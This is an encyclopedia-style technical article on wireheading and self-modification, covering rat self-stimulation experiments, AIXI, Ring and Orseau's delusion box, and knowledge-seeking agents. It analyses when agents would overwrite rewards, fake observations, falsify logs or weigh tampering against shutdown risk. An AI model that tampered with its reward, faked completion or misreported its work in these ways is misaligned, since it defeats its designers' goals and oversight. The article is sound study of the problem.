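# Wireheading and self-modification in agents that can alter their own reward, memory or goals

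## Reward, self-stimulation and the parts of itself an agent can change

In artificial intelligence, wireheading means that an agent raises its own reward by interfering with how that reward is produced or delivered, instead of by doing the task. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, in which a program chooses actions to maximize a numerical reward. The reward reaches the program through physical parts, such as a sensor, code or a memory cell, and an agent that can change those parts can get a high reward without doing the task. Self-modification is a closely related possibility, in which an agent's action changes its own future goal, memory, program or policy (the rule by which it chooses actions).

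The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction, which took the idea from experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* that a weak current to certain parts of a rat's brain works as a reward. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds had been using a hand-held button to give a rat quarter-second bursts of current when he noticed that the animal kept returning to the spot where it had received the last burst.

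The next experiments put rats in a box with a pedal that closed the circuit, and Olds (1958) reported the results in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. A rat whose pedal did nothing stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening. A rewarding current raised the count to 200 or more, and to as many as 7,000 an hour with the electrode in the best site. One animal pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again. Well-fed rats tolerated more painful foot shocks to reach the current than rats deprived of food for a day tolerated to reach a meal. But the rats' persistence depended on the electrode's site. One rat with an electrode in the forebrain pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the pedal for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours, which looks like ordinary satiation.

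Larry Niven turned the experiments into fiction in his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy* and the stories around it. In them, a wirehead is a person with an implant that sends current to the brain's pleasure centre, and wireheads usually die of self-neglect. Writers on AI adopted the word. The rats are an imperfect model of wireheading in machines, because people implanted the electrode and built the pedal, and the rat only had to step on it. An artificial agent might have to discover a shortcut to reward or create one.

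### Reward, utility and value

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) sets out the usual model, in which an agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle the agent emits an action $a$, and the environment returns a percept $e$, which consists of an observation $o$ (such as a camera image) and a reward $r$. The sequence of actions and percepts so far, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$, is the history, and a policy $\pi$ maps each history to the next action.

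Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, allow for goals other than reward. Their agent has a utility function $u$, which gives every history a number between 0 and 1. Plain reinforcement learning is the special case in which the utility is the reward last received. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later utility count for less, and the discounted return is the sum of utilities after this shrinking. The value function is the return to expect from a history $h$ onwards under a policy:

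$$V^{\pi}(h)=\mathbb{E}\left[u_t+\gamma u_{t+1}+\gamma^2u_{t+2}+\dots \mid h,\pi\right]$$

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value at any history.

Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 0.6 for every minute of cleaning. It could instead spend one minute, without reward, breaking into its own reward counter, and then receive 1 every minute. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, cleaning forever is worth $0.6/(1-0.9)=6$, and the break-in is worth $0+0.9+0.81+\dots=9$. With $\gamma=0.5$, cleaning is worth 1.2 and the break-in 1.0. In this example, tampering is worth more than cleaning exactly when $\gamma$ is above 0.6, so a robot that gives future rewards little enough weight keeps cleaning.

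AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, extends the scheme to an environment about which the agent knows nothing except that some computer program could generate it. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line, which in the notation used above becomes:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m}r_i\Big]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

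Here $a_{1:m}$ denotes all the actions from cycle 1 to cycle $m$, and $e_{1:m}$ all the percepts. The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that outputs exactly the percepts $e_{1:m}$ when a universal computer $U$ runs it on the actions $a_{1:m}$. Each such program is a hypothesis about the world. Its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a hypothesis ten bits shorter than another weighs 1,024 times as much. AIXI learns by excluding programs that contradict the history. The bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle $k$ to the end of the agent's life at cycle $m$. The alternating maxima and sums cover every possible future, taking the best action at each of the agent's turns and averaging over the percepts the environment might return.

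Nobody can run AIXI because it is only limit-computable. A procedure can produce guesses at the next action that eventually settle on the right one, but there is no general way to tell when they have settled. AIXI serves as a benchmark, and in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) it is the upper bound of the Legg–Hutter score, which measures intelligence by averaging an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

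In Hutter's 2003 model, the agent, AIXI, and its environment are two machines that share an input and an output tape. Each also has a private work tape that the other cannot reach, so AIXI cannot alter its own program or memory. Its reward is less secure because it comes from the environment, which AIXI's actions change. In 2012 Hutter asked whether AIXI would take drugs, meaning hack its reward system, and thought it unlikely because death would cut the reward short. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this family, describes wireheading as "almost by definition" the rational course for a reward maximiser. For the cleaning robot, whether wireheading is worthwhile depends largely on how long the stolen reward lasts. If the owner notices the break-in and switches the robot off for good ten minutes after it began, the break-in is worth about 5.5 at $\gamma=0.9$, less than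 the 6 from cleaning.

### Six things a cleaning robot could change

Give the robot some more detail. Its camera photographs the floor. A reward function, which is a small routine in its computer, turns the picture into a number that is higher when there is less dirt, and the learning program reads that number from memory. The robot might then alter any of the following:

- The observed reward. It overwrites the memory cell from which the learning program reads the number.
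- The reward function. It edits the routine so that every picture scores the maximum.
- The inputs to the reward function. It hangs a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera.
- Its memory or prompt. It enters in its log that it has already done the kitchen. If a language model steers the robot, it can do the same by editing its notes or its prompt, the text the model reads before it acts.
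- Its goal. It swaps "a clean floor" for "a full battery", or for something that every state of the world satisfies.
- Its policy or program. It installs a different rule for choosing actions, or a faster planner.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, use a different classification. They start from AIXI and move its parts one at a time into the environment, where its actions can affect them. This gives six targets: the reward signal, the reward function, the observation, the observation function (the mapping from the world to what the sensors deliver), the belief and the belief-update rule. Goals and policies are not included. For each target, they draw a causal graph and ask whether changing the target would affect reward.

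Whether a cleaning robot gains from tampering with its camera depends on how its reward is calculated. If the reward came directly from the true state of the floor, tampering would gain the robot nothing. Real reward functions use only observations, so the robot can get more reward by altering what its camera records. A designer can respond by basing the reward on the robot's belief about the floor. Covering the camera then no longer helps, because under sensible updating a black image is not evidence that the dirt has gone. But the belief is also stored in memory, so the robot could overwrite it with whichever belief earns the most reward, or replace the updating routine with one that always returns that belief.

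Majha and colleagues tested four of the six kinds of tampering, leaving out the two that involve beliefs, in grid worlds from 7 to 20 squares wide. The agents were approximations of AIXI that planned by sampling possible futures. They knew the grid from the start, except for where the reward dispenser was. In each variant, stepping on a blue tile triggered one kind of tampering. In the original version, which came with the demonstration software, the tile set all later rewards to the largest safe integer in the programming language, about $10^{16}$. Agents with a long enough planning horizon consistently went to the tile, while weaker ones sometimes did not.

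An agent may be able to change its reward function without official access to its own code. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a particular sequence of ordinary game moves execute arbitrary code. An agent playing the game could in principle use only the game's buttons to access a reward function on the same computer.

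### Four terms and their borders

Reward hacking is scoring well on the specified reward while failing the designer's intention, whether or not the agent touches the reward mechanism. Reward tampering is changing the reward function, its inputs or its output. Wireheading is raising one's own reward by interference of this kind instead of by doing the task, so that most wireheading is reward tampering under an older name. Self-modification is any action that changes the agent's own future policy, goal, memory or program. The robot can do these things separately or together:

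| What the robot does | Reward hacking | Reward tampering | Wireheading | Self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tips out its dustbin and cleans the floor again | yes | no | no | no |
| Hangs a photograph in front of its camera | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Writes the maximum into the cell that holds its reward | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adopts a goal that every state satisfies, while the true reward keeps arriving | no | no | no | yes |
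| Drives down the stairs and damages its computer | no | no | no | yes |
| Corrects a mistake in its reward function, as its owner would have wished | no | yes | no | yes |

The last row is a known problem case. Majha and colleagues define wireheading by whether an agent acts on anything besides the state of the world, and they concede that their definition may include a few helpful repairs of this sort. Sweeping dirt under the rug is harder to classify. The camera, the routine and the memory all work as built, which makes it plain reward hacking, but one could also say that the robot has put the rug between the dirt and the lens. The classification depends on where the state of the world ends and the observation begins, which Majha and colleagues admit is a difficult modelling choice.

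Everitt and colleagues use two chess examples to distinguish the terms more clearly. A general-purpose agent plays through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, it can submit a command that resets its own utility function to a constant 1. Doing so is self-modification, because the rewards come in as before and only the agent's scoring of them changes. Altering the chess program to reward lost games would instead be wireheading, which their theorems on self-modification do not cover. They also do not count ordinary learning as self-modification. A standard learning algorithm changes its preferred moves with experience, but the rule it uses to map histories to actions stays fixed.

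Some definitions of wireheading in the literature conflict. Everitt and colleagues state that wireheading "is not a form of self-modification", because they define it as subverting evidence or reward that comes from the environment. Majha and colleagues define it as corrupting the agent's internal structure, which very nearly makes it self-modification by definition. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as part of the agent. A reward counter on a robot's circuit board is inside the agent if the agent is the whole robot, but outside it if the agent is only the part that makes decisions.

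Opinions also differ on how wireheading relates to reward hacking. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as the subset of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement. Majha and colleagues treat it as a separate category from specification gaming, their term for exploiting flaws in the design of a reward function, and conjecture that the two together cover every way an agent's goals can diverge from its designer's. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* has the narrowest definition, which covers only tampering with the signal that enters the learning algorithm. It uses other names for tampering with sensors or with the reward function. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* applies the word to any intervention by an agent in the provision of its own reward.

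Keeping some distinction between these cases is useful in practice because they need different fixes. A better-written reward function can fix the dustbin trick, but not the photograph or the memory cell. For those two, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* calls for architectures in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it.

From here on, "wireheading" has the broad meaning given in the table, which includes tampering with the reward signal, the reward function or that function's inputs. It is a kind of reward hacking, and it overlaps with self-modification wherever the reward machinery is part of the agent. Reward tampering also includes what *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* calls feedback tampering, where an agent influences how people train or update its reward function. Under these definitions,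 Ring and Orseau's delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it, is a model of wireheading. The hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues belong to the theory of self-modification.

### What is optimal and what a learner does

The break-in scores 9 under the objective and cleaning scores 6, but a robot in training may never learn the higher-scoring policy. Suppose the robot starts with an estimate of zero for both actions, revises each estimate only from experience, always takes the action with the higher estimate, and happens to clean first. Cleaning gives a reward of 0.6, so its estimate rises above zero and the robot never tries the break-in. Olds's rats avoided this problem because the pedal lay where they would step on it anyway, and many learning algorithms avoid it by taking some actions at random.

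Training uses reward to adjust a program, but the resulting program may not have reward as its aim, even after it has found the shortcut. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* warns against equating a reward function with the final goal of the policy trained on it. Theorems about AIXI and its relatives concern optimal behaviour, so they are evidence about a trained system only to the extent that training has brought it near the optimum. Experiments are needed to determine how near it is.

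In some small simulated worlds, agents given a tamper action rarely solve the task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained agents on an internal reward modelled on satisfying a bodily need, in a grid puzzle called DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key and open a door. The agents solved the puzzle in 2 of 80 runs with a tamper action available, and in 71 of 80 without it. A replication added a penalty of 0.01 for each use of the tamper action, small enough that the optimal policy on a small grid would still tamper. The trained agents solved 3 of 20 runs with the action available and 20 of 20 without it. For another task, the forecast was 6 solved runs out of 20 with tampering available, but the agents solved none.

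## Agents that can overwrite what they observe

The argument that AIXI would tamper with its reward circulated on mailing lists for years before anyone built tampering into a formal model. In April 2002 Hutter invited the members of one list to discuss his work, and Wei Dai (2002) replied in *Re: decision theory papers*. Dai pointed out that rewards in Hutter's model come from the environment, so some part of the environment has to evaluate the agent's decisions and encode what its designers really want. Unless that evaluator is as intelligent as the agent, the agent can exploit its weaknesses and collect reward without achieving anything, which Dai compared to drug abuse. He proposed moving the evaluation inside the agent and defining the agent's objectives over the state of the environment itself, not just the information the agent receives from it. He expected the theory to be very difficult.

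According to LessWrong's wiki entry on the delusion box (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, similarly argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. The entry cites a post to the mailing list SL4, apparently from January 2005. In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Yudkowsky told the AI researcher Bill Hibbard that he would have liked to use AIXI as a "mathematically clear example" of a related problem in a book chapter, but that introducing it would have taken too much space.

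In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) modeled an AIXI-like agent with direct control over its own inputs and asked which kinds of agent would use that control.

### The inner environment and the box

The model splits the world outside the agent in two. The inner environment is where the task is. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent, and everything the agent observes passes through it. If the inner environment emits the observation $o^e_t$ at step $t$, the agent receives

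$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

where $d_t$ is a function from observations to observations. The agent writes this function itself. Each of its actions is a pair $a_t=\langle d_t,a^e_t\rangle$, made up of a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At the start the box runs the identity function, which lets every observation through unchanged.

The box can represent several of the cleaning robot's tricks. Hanging a photograph in front of the camera corresponds to a function that ignores its input and always returns a clean floor. Overwriting the memory cell that holds the reward corresponds to a function that changes the reward but not the image. In both cases the robot also chooses an ordinary action at the same step, which could even be cleaning.

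Apart from the box, the agent works much like AIXI, with a prior $\rho$ over the programs that might be its environment. A horizon function takes the place of the discount factor and determines how much each future step counts. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in their utility and horizon functions:

| Agent | Utility at each step | Weight of future steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in the latest observation, between 0 and 1 | Equal for every step up to $m$ steps ahead, then zero |
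| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once, and otherwise 0 | Halves with every step |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | Equal for every step up to $m$ steps ahead, then zero |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, which rises as the history $h$ rules out more possible environments | Only the step exactly $m$ steps ahead counts |

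Ring and Orseau argue that the first three will use the box. The knowledge-seeker will not use it consistently, because it cannot learn more about the inner environment from observations it has written itself.

### How sure the reward-seeker has to be

The reward-seeker's observation has two parts, $o_t=\langle\tilde o_t,r_t\rangle$, where $r_t$ is the reward and $\tilde o_t$ is everything else. A very short program can make the box replace $r_t$ with 1, the highest possible reward, and leave $\tilde o_t$ unchanged. The agent would then have maximum utility at every step. Only uncertainty about whether the box exists could keep the agent from using it this way.

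Let $P$ be the agent's credence that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects per step if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P\cdot 1$ per step, even if the attempt earns nothing in a world without a box. Playing honestly is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)\cdot 1$. The agent therefore uses the box once

$$P>P\bar r+1-P$$

Moving the terms with $P$ to the left gives $P(2-\bar r)>1$, and so

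$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects no reward from honest play uses the box once its credence that the box is there exceeds 0.5. The required credence rises to 0.67 at $\bar r=0.5$ and to 0.91 at $\bar r=0.9$, because an agent that is already doing well has less to gain from the box.

These figures favor honest play. The last term in the honest value assumes that the agent earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step if there is no box, although the same honest play earns only $\bar r$ if there is one. The calculation also assigns no value to a failed attempt to use the box. Ring and Orseau therefore claim only that the agent starts using the box *no later than* when its credence passes the threshold.

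It could start much earlier if honest play earned $\bar r$ in both kinds of world, because the condition would then reduce to $P>\bar r$. This makes little difference at $\bar r=0.9$, but at $\bar r=0$ any nonzero credence is enough.

The agent could also just test the box. Suppose that one step is enough to find out whether it works, and that the agent cares equally about the next $N$ steps. If there is a box, the agent gains $N(1-\bar r)$ by testing it and then continuing to use it. If there is none, it wastes one step, which costs at most 1. The test is worthwhile when $P\cdot N(1-\bar r)>1-P$, or

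$$P>\frac{1}{1+N(1-\bar r)}$$

With $N=1$ this is Ring and Orseau's threshold again. With a longer horizon it falls quickly, even if the agent still expects perfect rewards in a world without a box:

| Expected reward without the box, $\bar r$ | Ring and Orseau's threshold | Honest play earns $\bar r$ in both worlds | One-step test, 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
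| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

An agent's doubt about the box keeps it doing the task only if testing the box would lose the agent a lot of reward, or if the agent plans only a few steps ahead.

### A tile that sets reward to the maximum

The wireheading demonstration in *AIXIjs* gives a reward-seeking agent access to a blue tile that sets all later rewards to the maximum. The agent, which plans six steps ahead, explored normally in search of the reward dispenser until the blue tile came within six steps, then went straight to the tile.

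In Ring and Orseau's model, every action includes a program for the delusion box, so the agent can cheat at any step. On the grid, distance matters, and a blue tile seven steps away has no effect on the agent's plans. The demonstration therefore tests planning. It does not show that an agent would discover tampering by itself, because the agent's model of the grid already included what the tile does.

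After the agent reached the tile, all actions earned the same reward, so it had no reason to prefer useful ones. The same is true of a reward-seeker with a delusion box, because doing its task no longer affects its utility. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties by taking the first action in alphabetical order, so a cleaning robot of this type would keep cleaning only if "clean" came first alphabetically among its actions.

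### Faking a goal and faking a prediction

The goal-seeker's goal is part of its own utility function, which checks whether the observations so far satisfy some condition. The agent receives no reward signal. If the cleaning robot's goal is to see three pictures of a clean floor in a row, it can program the box to show it those pictures.

Since the weight of the future halves with every step, reaching the goal after $n$ steps is worth $2^{-n}$. Let $k$ be the length of the shortest sequence of observations that would satisfy the goal, and $l$ the number of steps that honest work takes. Using the box is worth at least $P\cdot2^{-k}$ and honest work at most $2^{-l}$, so the agent uses the box no later than when

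$$P>2^{\,k-l}$$

If the robot needs three pictures and honest cleaning takes ten steps, a credence of $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%, is enough. If honest cleaning takes four steps, the agent needs a credence of one half. If it takes three, the box saves no time, so this argument gives the agent no reason to use it. At least for an agent this impatient, the incentive to fake completion is strongest when the task is long and the proof of completion is short.

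The prediction-seeker seeks inputs it can predict. It could use Solomonoff induction, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, and at each step predict the observation that is most likely under the hypotheses it has not ruled out. Every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The agent can therefore make at most about $-\log_2\rho(q)$ errors before it has learned the true environment $q$, where $\rho(q)$ is the prior weight of $q$. If that weight is $2^{-20}$ (about one in a million), the limit is about 20 errors.

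The agent makes fewer errors learning that *some* box exists than learning everything about the particular world that contains it, because the possible worlds with a box together have more prior weight than the true world alone. If their combined weight is one eighth, about three errors are enough. Once worlds with a box make up more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to output something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, so it never has to learn the rest of the true world.

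In this example, the prediction-seeker makes about 17 fewer errors by using the box. The gain is bounded because the model's environments are deterministic programs, so an agent that kept watching the inner environment would eventually predict it perfectly. But under AIXI's prior, the number of errors is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program for the world, which could be enormous for a world as complicated as ours.

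The reward-seeker alters one number and can still see the world, but the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see it. Ring and Orseau think this makes those two more like human drug users than the reward-seeker is.

### Statements, not theorems

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than "theorems" and "proofs" because, they say, the reasoning is less rigorous, although they give proofs where they can. The argument about the reward-seeker is a short piece of algebra that is hard to dispute if one accepts the premises. The arguments about the other agents are less rigorous. The one about the prediction-seeker relies on an approximate count of errors, and the claim about the knowledge-seeker covers only a version that already knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau expect the learning versions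 of all four agents to end up behaving like fully informed ones, but do not prove it. One reason for caution is Orseau's 2010 finding, cited in *AIXIjs*, that AIXI does not explore enough to guarantee that it will act optimally in the long run.

A learning agent does not start out knowing about the box, or that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored, and that its credence in the box is as high as their argument requires. An agent with unlucky prior beliefs might never explore enough to reach that credence. *AIXIjs* tests a prior devised by Leike and Hutter that makes the agent nearly certain that the squares next to it are traps. It expects to lose 5 units of reward per step forever if it falls into a trap, but only 1 per step if it stays put. There are no traps, but the agent stays in its corner for the whole simulation and never finds out. An agent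 with similar beliefs about programming the box would leave it alone, however useful the box might be.

Another premise is that the agents lose nothing by using the box, because the inner environment cannot read the box's program and the agents are immortal. A designer might try to deter tampering by punishing the agent for it. This would fail with a reward-seeker, because the punishment is a low reward, which the box would change to 1 before the agent received it. But the box cannot undo a shutdown. If the agent will be switched off for tampering, then, as with the cleaning robot's break-in, tampering is worthwhile only if the agent can collect the altered reward for long enough. For an agent that cares equally about the next 100 steps, that means more than $100\bar r$ steps, where $\bar r$ is its average reward per step without tampering. The threshold is 50 steps if that average is 0.5,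 and 90 if it is 0.9. Ring and Orseau drop the assumption of immortality in the second half of their paper, where the agent's program is stored in the world and the world can change it.

Better self-modification rules would not remove the incentive either. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Ring and Orseau note that this design would not prevent an agent from using the box. The proof would use the same utility function that makes the box attractive.

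The key premise is that reward is part of the observation. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) calls the delusion box a precise analogy to Olds and Milner's rats for the reward-seeker, because in both cases an action directly raises the subject's reward. Agents without a reward signal have nothing that corresponds exactly to the rat's electrode, and for them Hibbard regards the box as a natural extension of the idea.

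Removing the reward signal is not enough to solve the problem. The goal-seeker has no reward signal and does its own evaluating, which was the first of Dai's two changes, but it still uses the box because it judges success by its observations. The forum post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* describes the same weakness in an agent that optimizes over the input it receives: given the chance, it would hack its input channel to observe only good things. Dai's second change is meant to fix this weakness by giving the agent objectives about the environment itself.

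The knowledge-seeker's utility also depends only on its history of actions and observations, yet Ring and Orseau argue that this agent mostly leaves the box alone. An agent that scores its own observations has a reason to use the box only if it can write observations that score well. It can easily write a reward of 1, a picture of a clean floor or a row of zeros, but it cannot use the box to give itself new information about the inner environment.

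## Agents that seek knowledge instead of reward

A knowledge-seeking agent receives no external reward, and its utility depends only on how much it learns about its environment. Laurent Orseau introduced the design in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) to make agents more autonomous. In the 2014 journal version of the paper, he writes that AIXI is arguably an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent, because it depends on rewards from a "teacher" who defines its tasks. A knowledge-seeking agent needs no teacher. It also avoids the usual conflict between exploring and exploiting what it already knows, because exploring is its whole task.

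### Three measures of what an agent learns

The agent has a set of hypotheses about its environment. Each hypothesis $\nu$ has a weight $w(\nu)$ and gives the next percept $e$ a probability $\nu(e)$. The agent's own prediction is the weighted average

$$\xi(e)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(e)$$

After observing $e$, the agent multiplies each weight by $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$, so hypotheses that predicted the percept well gain weight. The notation omits the history and the chosen action, on which all these quantities also depend. The agent's uncertainty is the entropy of its weights, $\mathrm{Ent}(w)=-\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2 w(\nu)$, which is 0 bits if the agent is certain and 1 bit if its weight is split equally between two hypotheses.

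*AIXIjs* implements three knowledge-seekers, which differ only in their utility functions:

$$u_{\text{Square}}(e)=-\xi(e)$$

$$u_{\text{Shannon}}(e)=-\log_2\xi(e)$$

$$u_{\text{KL}}(e)=\mathrm{Ent}(w)-\mathrm{Ent}(w(\cdot\mid e))$$

The Square and Shannon agents come from Orseau's 2011 paper. Both are entropy-seeking, meaning they look for percepts they consider improbable. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker, whose utility is $-\rho(h)$, is a Square agent that applies the formula to the whole history. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the Kullback-Leibler (KL) agent, which is information-seeking. Its utility is the drop in its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.

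Suppose the cleaning robot's charging dock is in one of four rooms, all equally likely. If the robot looks into one room, it finds the dock with probability 1/4 and gains 2 bits. Otherwise three rooms remain and it gains 0.42 bits, so the expected gain is 0.81 bits. If it instead looks down the corridor and sees which half of the house contains the dock, it gains 1 bit. The Shannon, KL and Square agents all choose the corridor. The Square agent's expected utility is $-0.5$ for the corridor and $-0.625$ for looking into one room.

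The KL agent's utility can be negative on a single step. A robot that is 90% sure the dock is in the kitchen, and then sees something that makes the kitchen and the hall equally likely, loses about half a bit. But its *expected* gain from an observation is

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)=\sum_e\nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$ measures how far the prediction of $\nu$ is from the average prediction, and it is never negative. The robot therefore never expects to gain by avoiding evidence.

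### Why the delusion box has little to offer

Ring and Orseau's argument that a knowledge-seeker will not use the delusion box all the time has five steps:

1. The agent's utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the hypotheses that fit the history. The agent can raise its utility only by ruling out hypotheses.
2. In a deterministic world, an observation rules out a hypothesis only if that hypothesis predicted something else.
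3. If the agent programs the box to show a particular picture, every hypothesis that includes a working box predicts that picture, whatever else it implies about the inner environment. The picture rules out none of them.
4. An agent that always uses the box this way therefore cannot push $\rho(h)$ below the combined weight of all the hypotheses with a box.
5. The true world is only one of these hypotheses and has less weight than all of them together. By observing the inner environment, the agent can rule out others and bring $\rho(h)$ closer to the weight of the true world.

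In the earlier example, worlds with a box have a combined weight of one eighth and the true world has a weight of $2^{-20}$. An agent that always uses the box can narrow down the possibilities by at most 3 bits, while one that observes the inner environment can approach 20 bits.

The conclusion is only that the agent will not use the box consistently. It may still try the box once, since that is a good way to find out whether the box exists. The agent also has no reason to avoid a program that just swaps two colors in the picture, because the swap loses no information.

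Ring and Orseau make this argument for an agent that already knows the true world. They use the true world only to forecast what the agent will observe after each action. They score the resulting history by the original prior $\rho$, as if the agent had started in ignorance, so it can still count as learning.

The argument for the KL agent does not require a deterministic world. Once the agent is sure that the box works, every remaining hypothesis gives the written picture a probability of 1. Their average $\xi$ does too, so every divergence in the formula is zero and the agent expects to learn nothing.

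In Muehlhauser's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explained that an agent cannot introduce new knowledge into its environment because it already knows what it would introduce. He suspected that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function an agent cannot fake, though he was not completely sure.

This argument assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power and so knows what any program it writes will output. An agent with less computing power could load the box with a pseudorandom number generator and be surprised by every number. The argument also assumes that the agent remembers writing the observations itself. A real KL agent would store its weights in physical memory. If it computed its utility from whatever that memory contained, it could change the weights to make itself certain of an arbitrary hypothesis, and their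 entropy would fall to zero without the agent learning anything. Orseau's argument is about faked observations and does not rule out this kind of tampering.

### Surprise without information

In a deterministic world, anything that surprises the agent also teaches it something. In a noisy world, a surprise may be pure chance, and the entropy-seeking agents cannot tell the difference. The KL agent can, because its expected gain is also equal to

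$$\mathrm{Ent}(\xi)-\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu)$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the next percept is to the agent. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be, on average, if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. In deterministic worlds the second term is zero, so each action has the same expected utility for the Shannon agent as for the KL agent.

Suppose an agent considers two worlds equally likely and has three actions. Action A shows one of 256 symbols at random, with the same odds in both worlds. Action B shows a 0 in one world and a 1 in the other. Action C flips a biased coin, which lands heads 75% of the time in one world and 25% in the other.

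| Action | Expected Square utility | Entropy (Shannon), bits | Information (KL), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: random symbol | −0.004 | 8 | 0 |
| B: identifies the world | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| C: biased coin | −0.5 | 1 | 0.19 |

Both entropy-seekers choose A, which gives no evidence about which world is real. They are indifferent between B and C, although B shows which world is real and C gives only partial evidence. The KL agent chooses B.

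The entropy-seeking agents do no better when the choice is repeated. B is worth something only once, while A supplies another 8 bits of entropy every time, so the Shannon agent never chooses B. Noise with only three equally likely symbols would be enough to produce this result, since its entropy of 1.58 bits is already more than B offers.

Orseau acknowledged this flaw in the interview, saying that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever and that "one could well consider this as 'self-delusion'". This would be reward hacking, with the utility function in place of the reward, because the agent scores well without learning what its designer wanted it to learn. It would not be wireheading as defined here, because the agent does not alter the machinery that computes its utility.

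*AIXIjs* used a demonstration called "Hooked on noise" to test whether noise can trap an entropy-seeking agent. A tile next to the agent's starting position emitted random percepts from an alphabet so large that each percept was less probable than anything the agent expected to find by exploring. The Square and Shannon agents stopped exploring and kept watching the tile, while the KL agent ignored it and explored normally. The test was deliberately adversarial, so it doesn't show how often noise would trap entropy-seekers in an ordinary environment.

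A second experiment used a 10 by 10 maze without the special tile. The only noise came from a reward dispenser that paid out 75% of the time. The table gives the percentage of the maze that each agent had visited after 200 steps, as the mean of 50 runs plus or minus one standard deviation:

| Agent | Knows everything except where the dispenser is | Has to learn about every tile |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
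| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

The KL agent did best in both conditions, but its score in the first column overstates its skill. After finding the dispenser it had nothing left to learn, so it wandered at random and happened to reach new tiles. The entropy-seekers stayed at the dispenser to watch its irregular payouts. In the second condition, the KL agent had to learn about each tile separately, so it kept exploring deliberately.

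The Shannon agent's low score in the second condition may be partly a planning problem. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter point out in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that the agent's utility grows without limit as a percept's probability approaches zero. The planner needs an upper limit to compare actions, so the experimenters had to choose one arbitrarily.

The entropy-seekers also collected more reward than a reward-seeking agent with the same prior and planner. The maze favored them because its only source of noise was also its only source of reward, but in theory the reward-seeker should have done at least as well. *AIXIjs* considers two explanations, that the planner has a bug or that noise is easier to search for than reward, but finds both implausible and leaves the result unexplained. This is a reason to treat the exact scores with caution.

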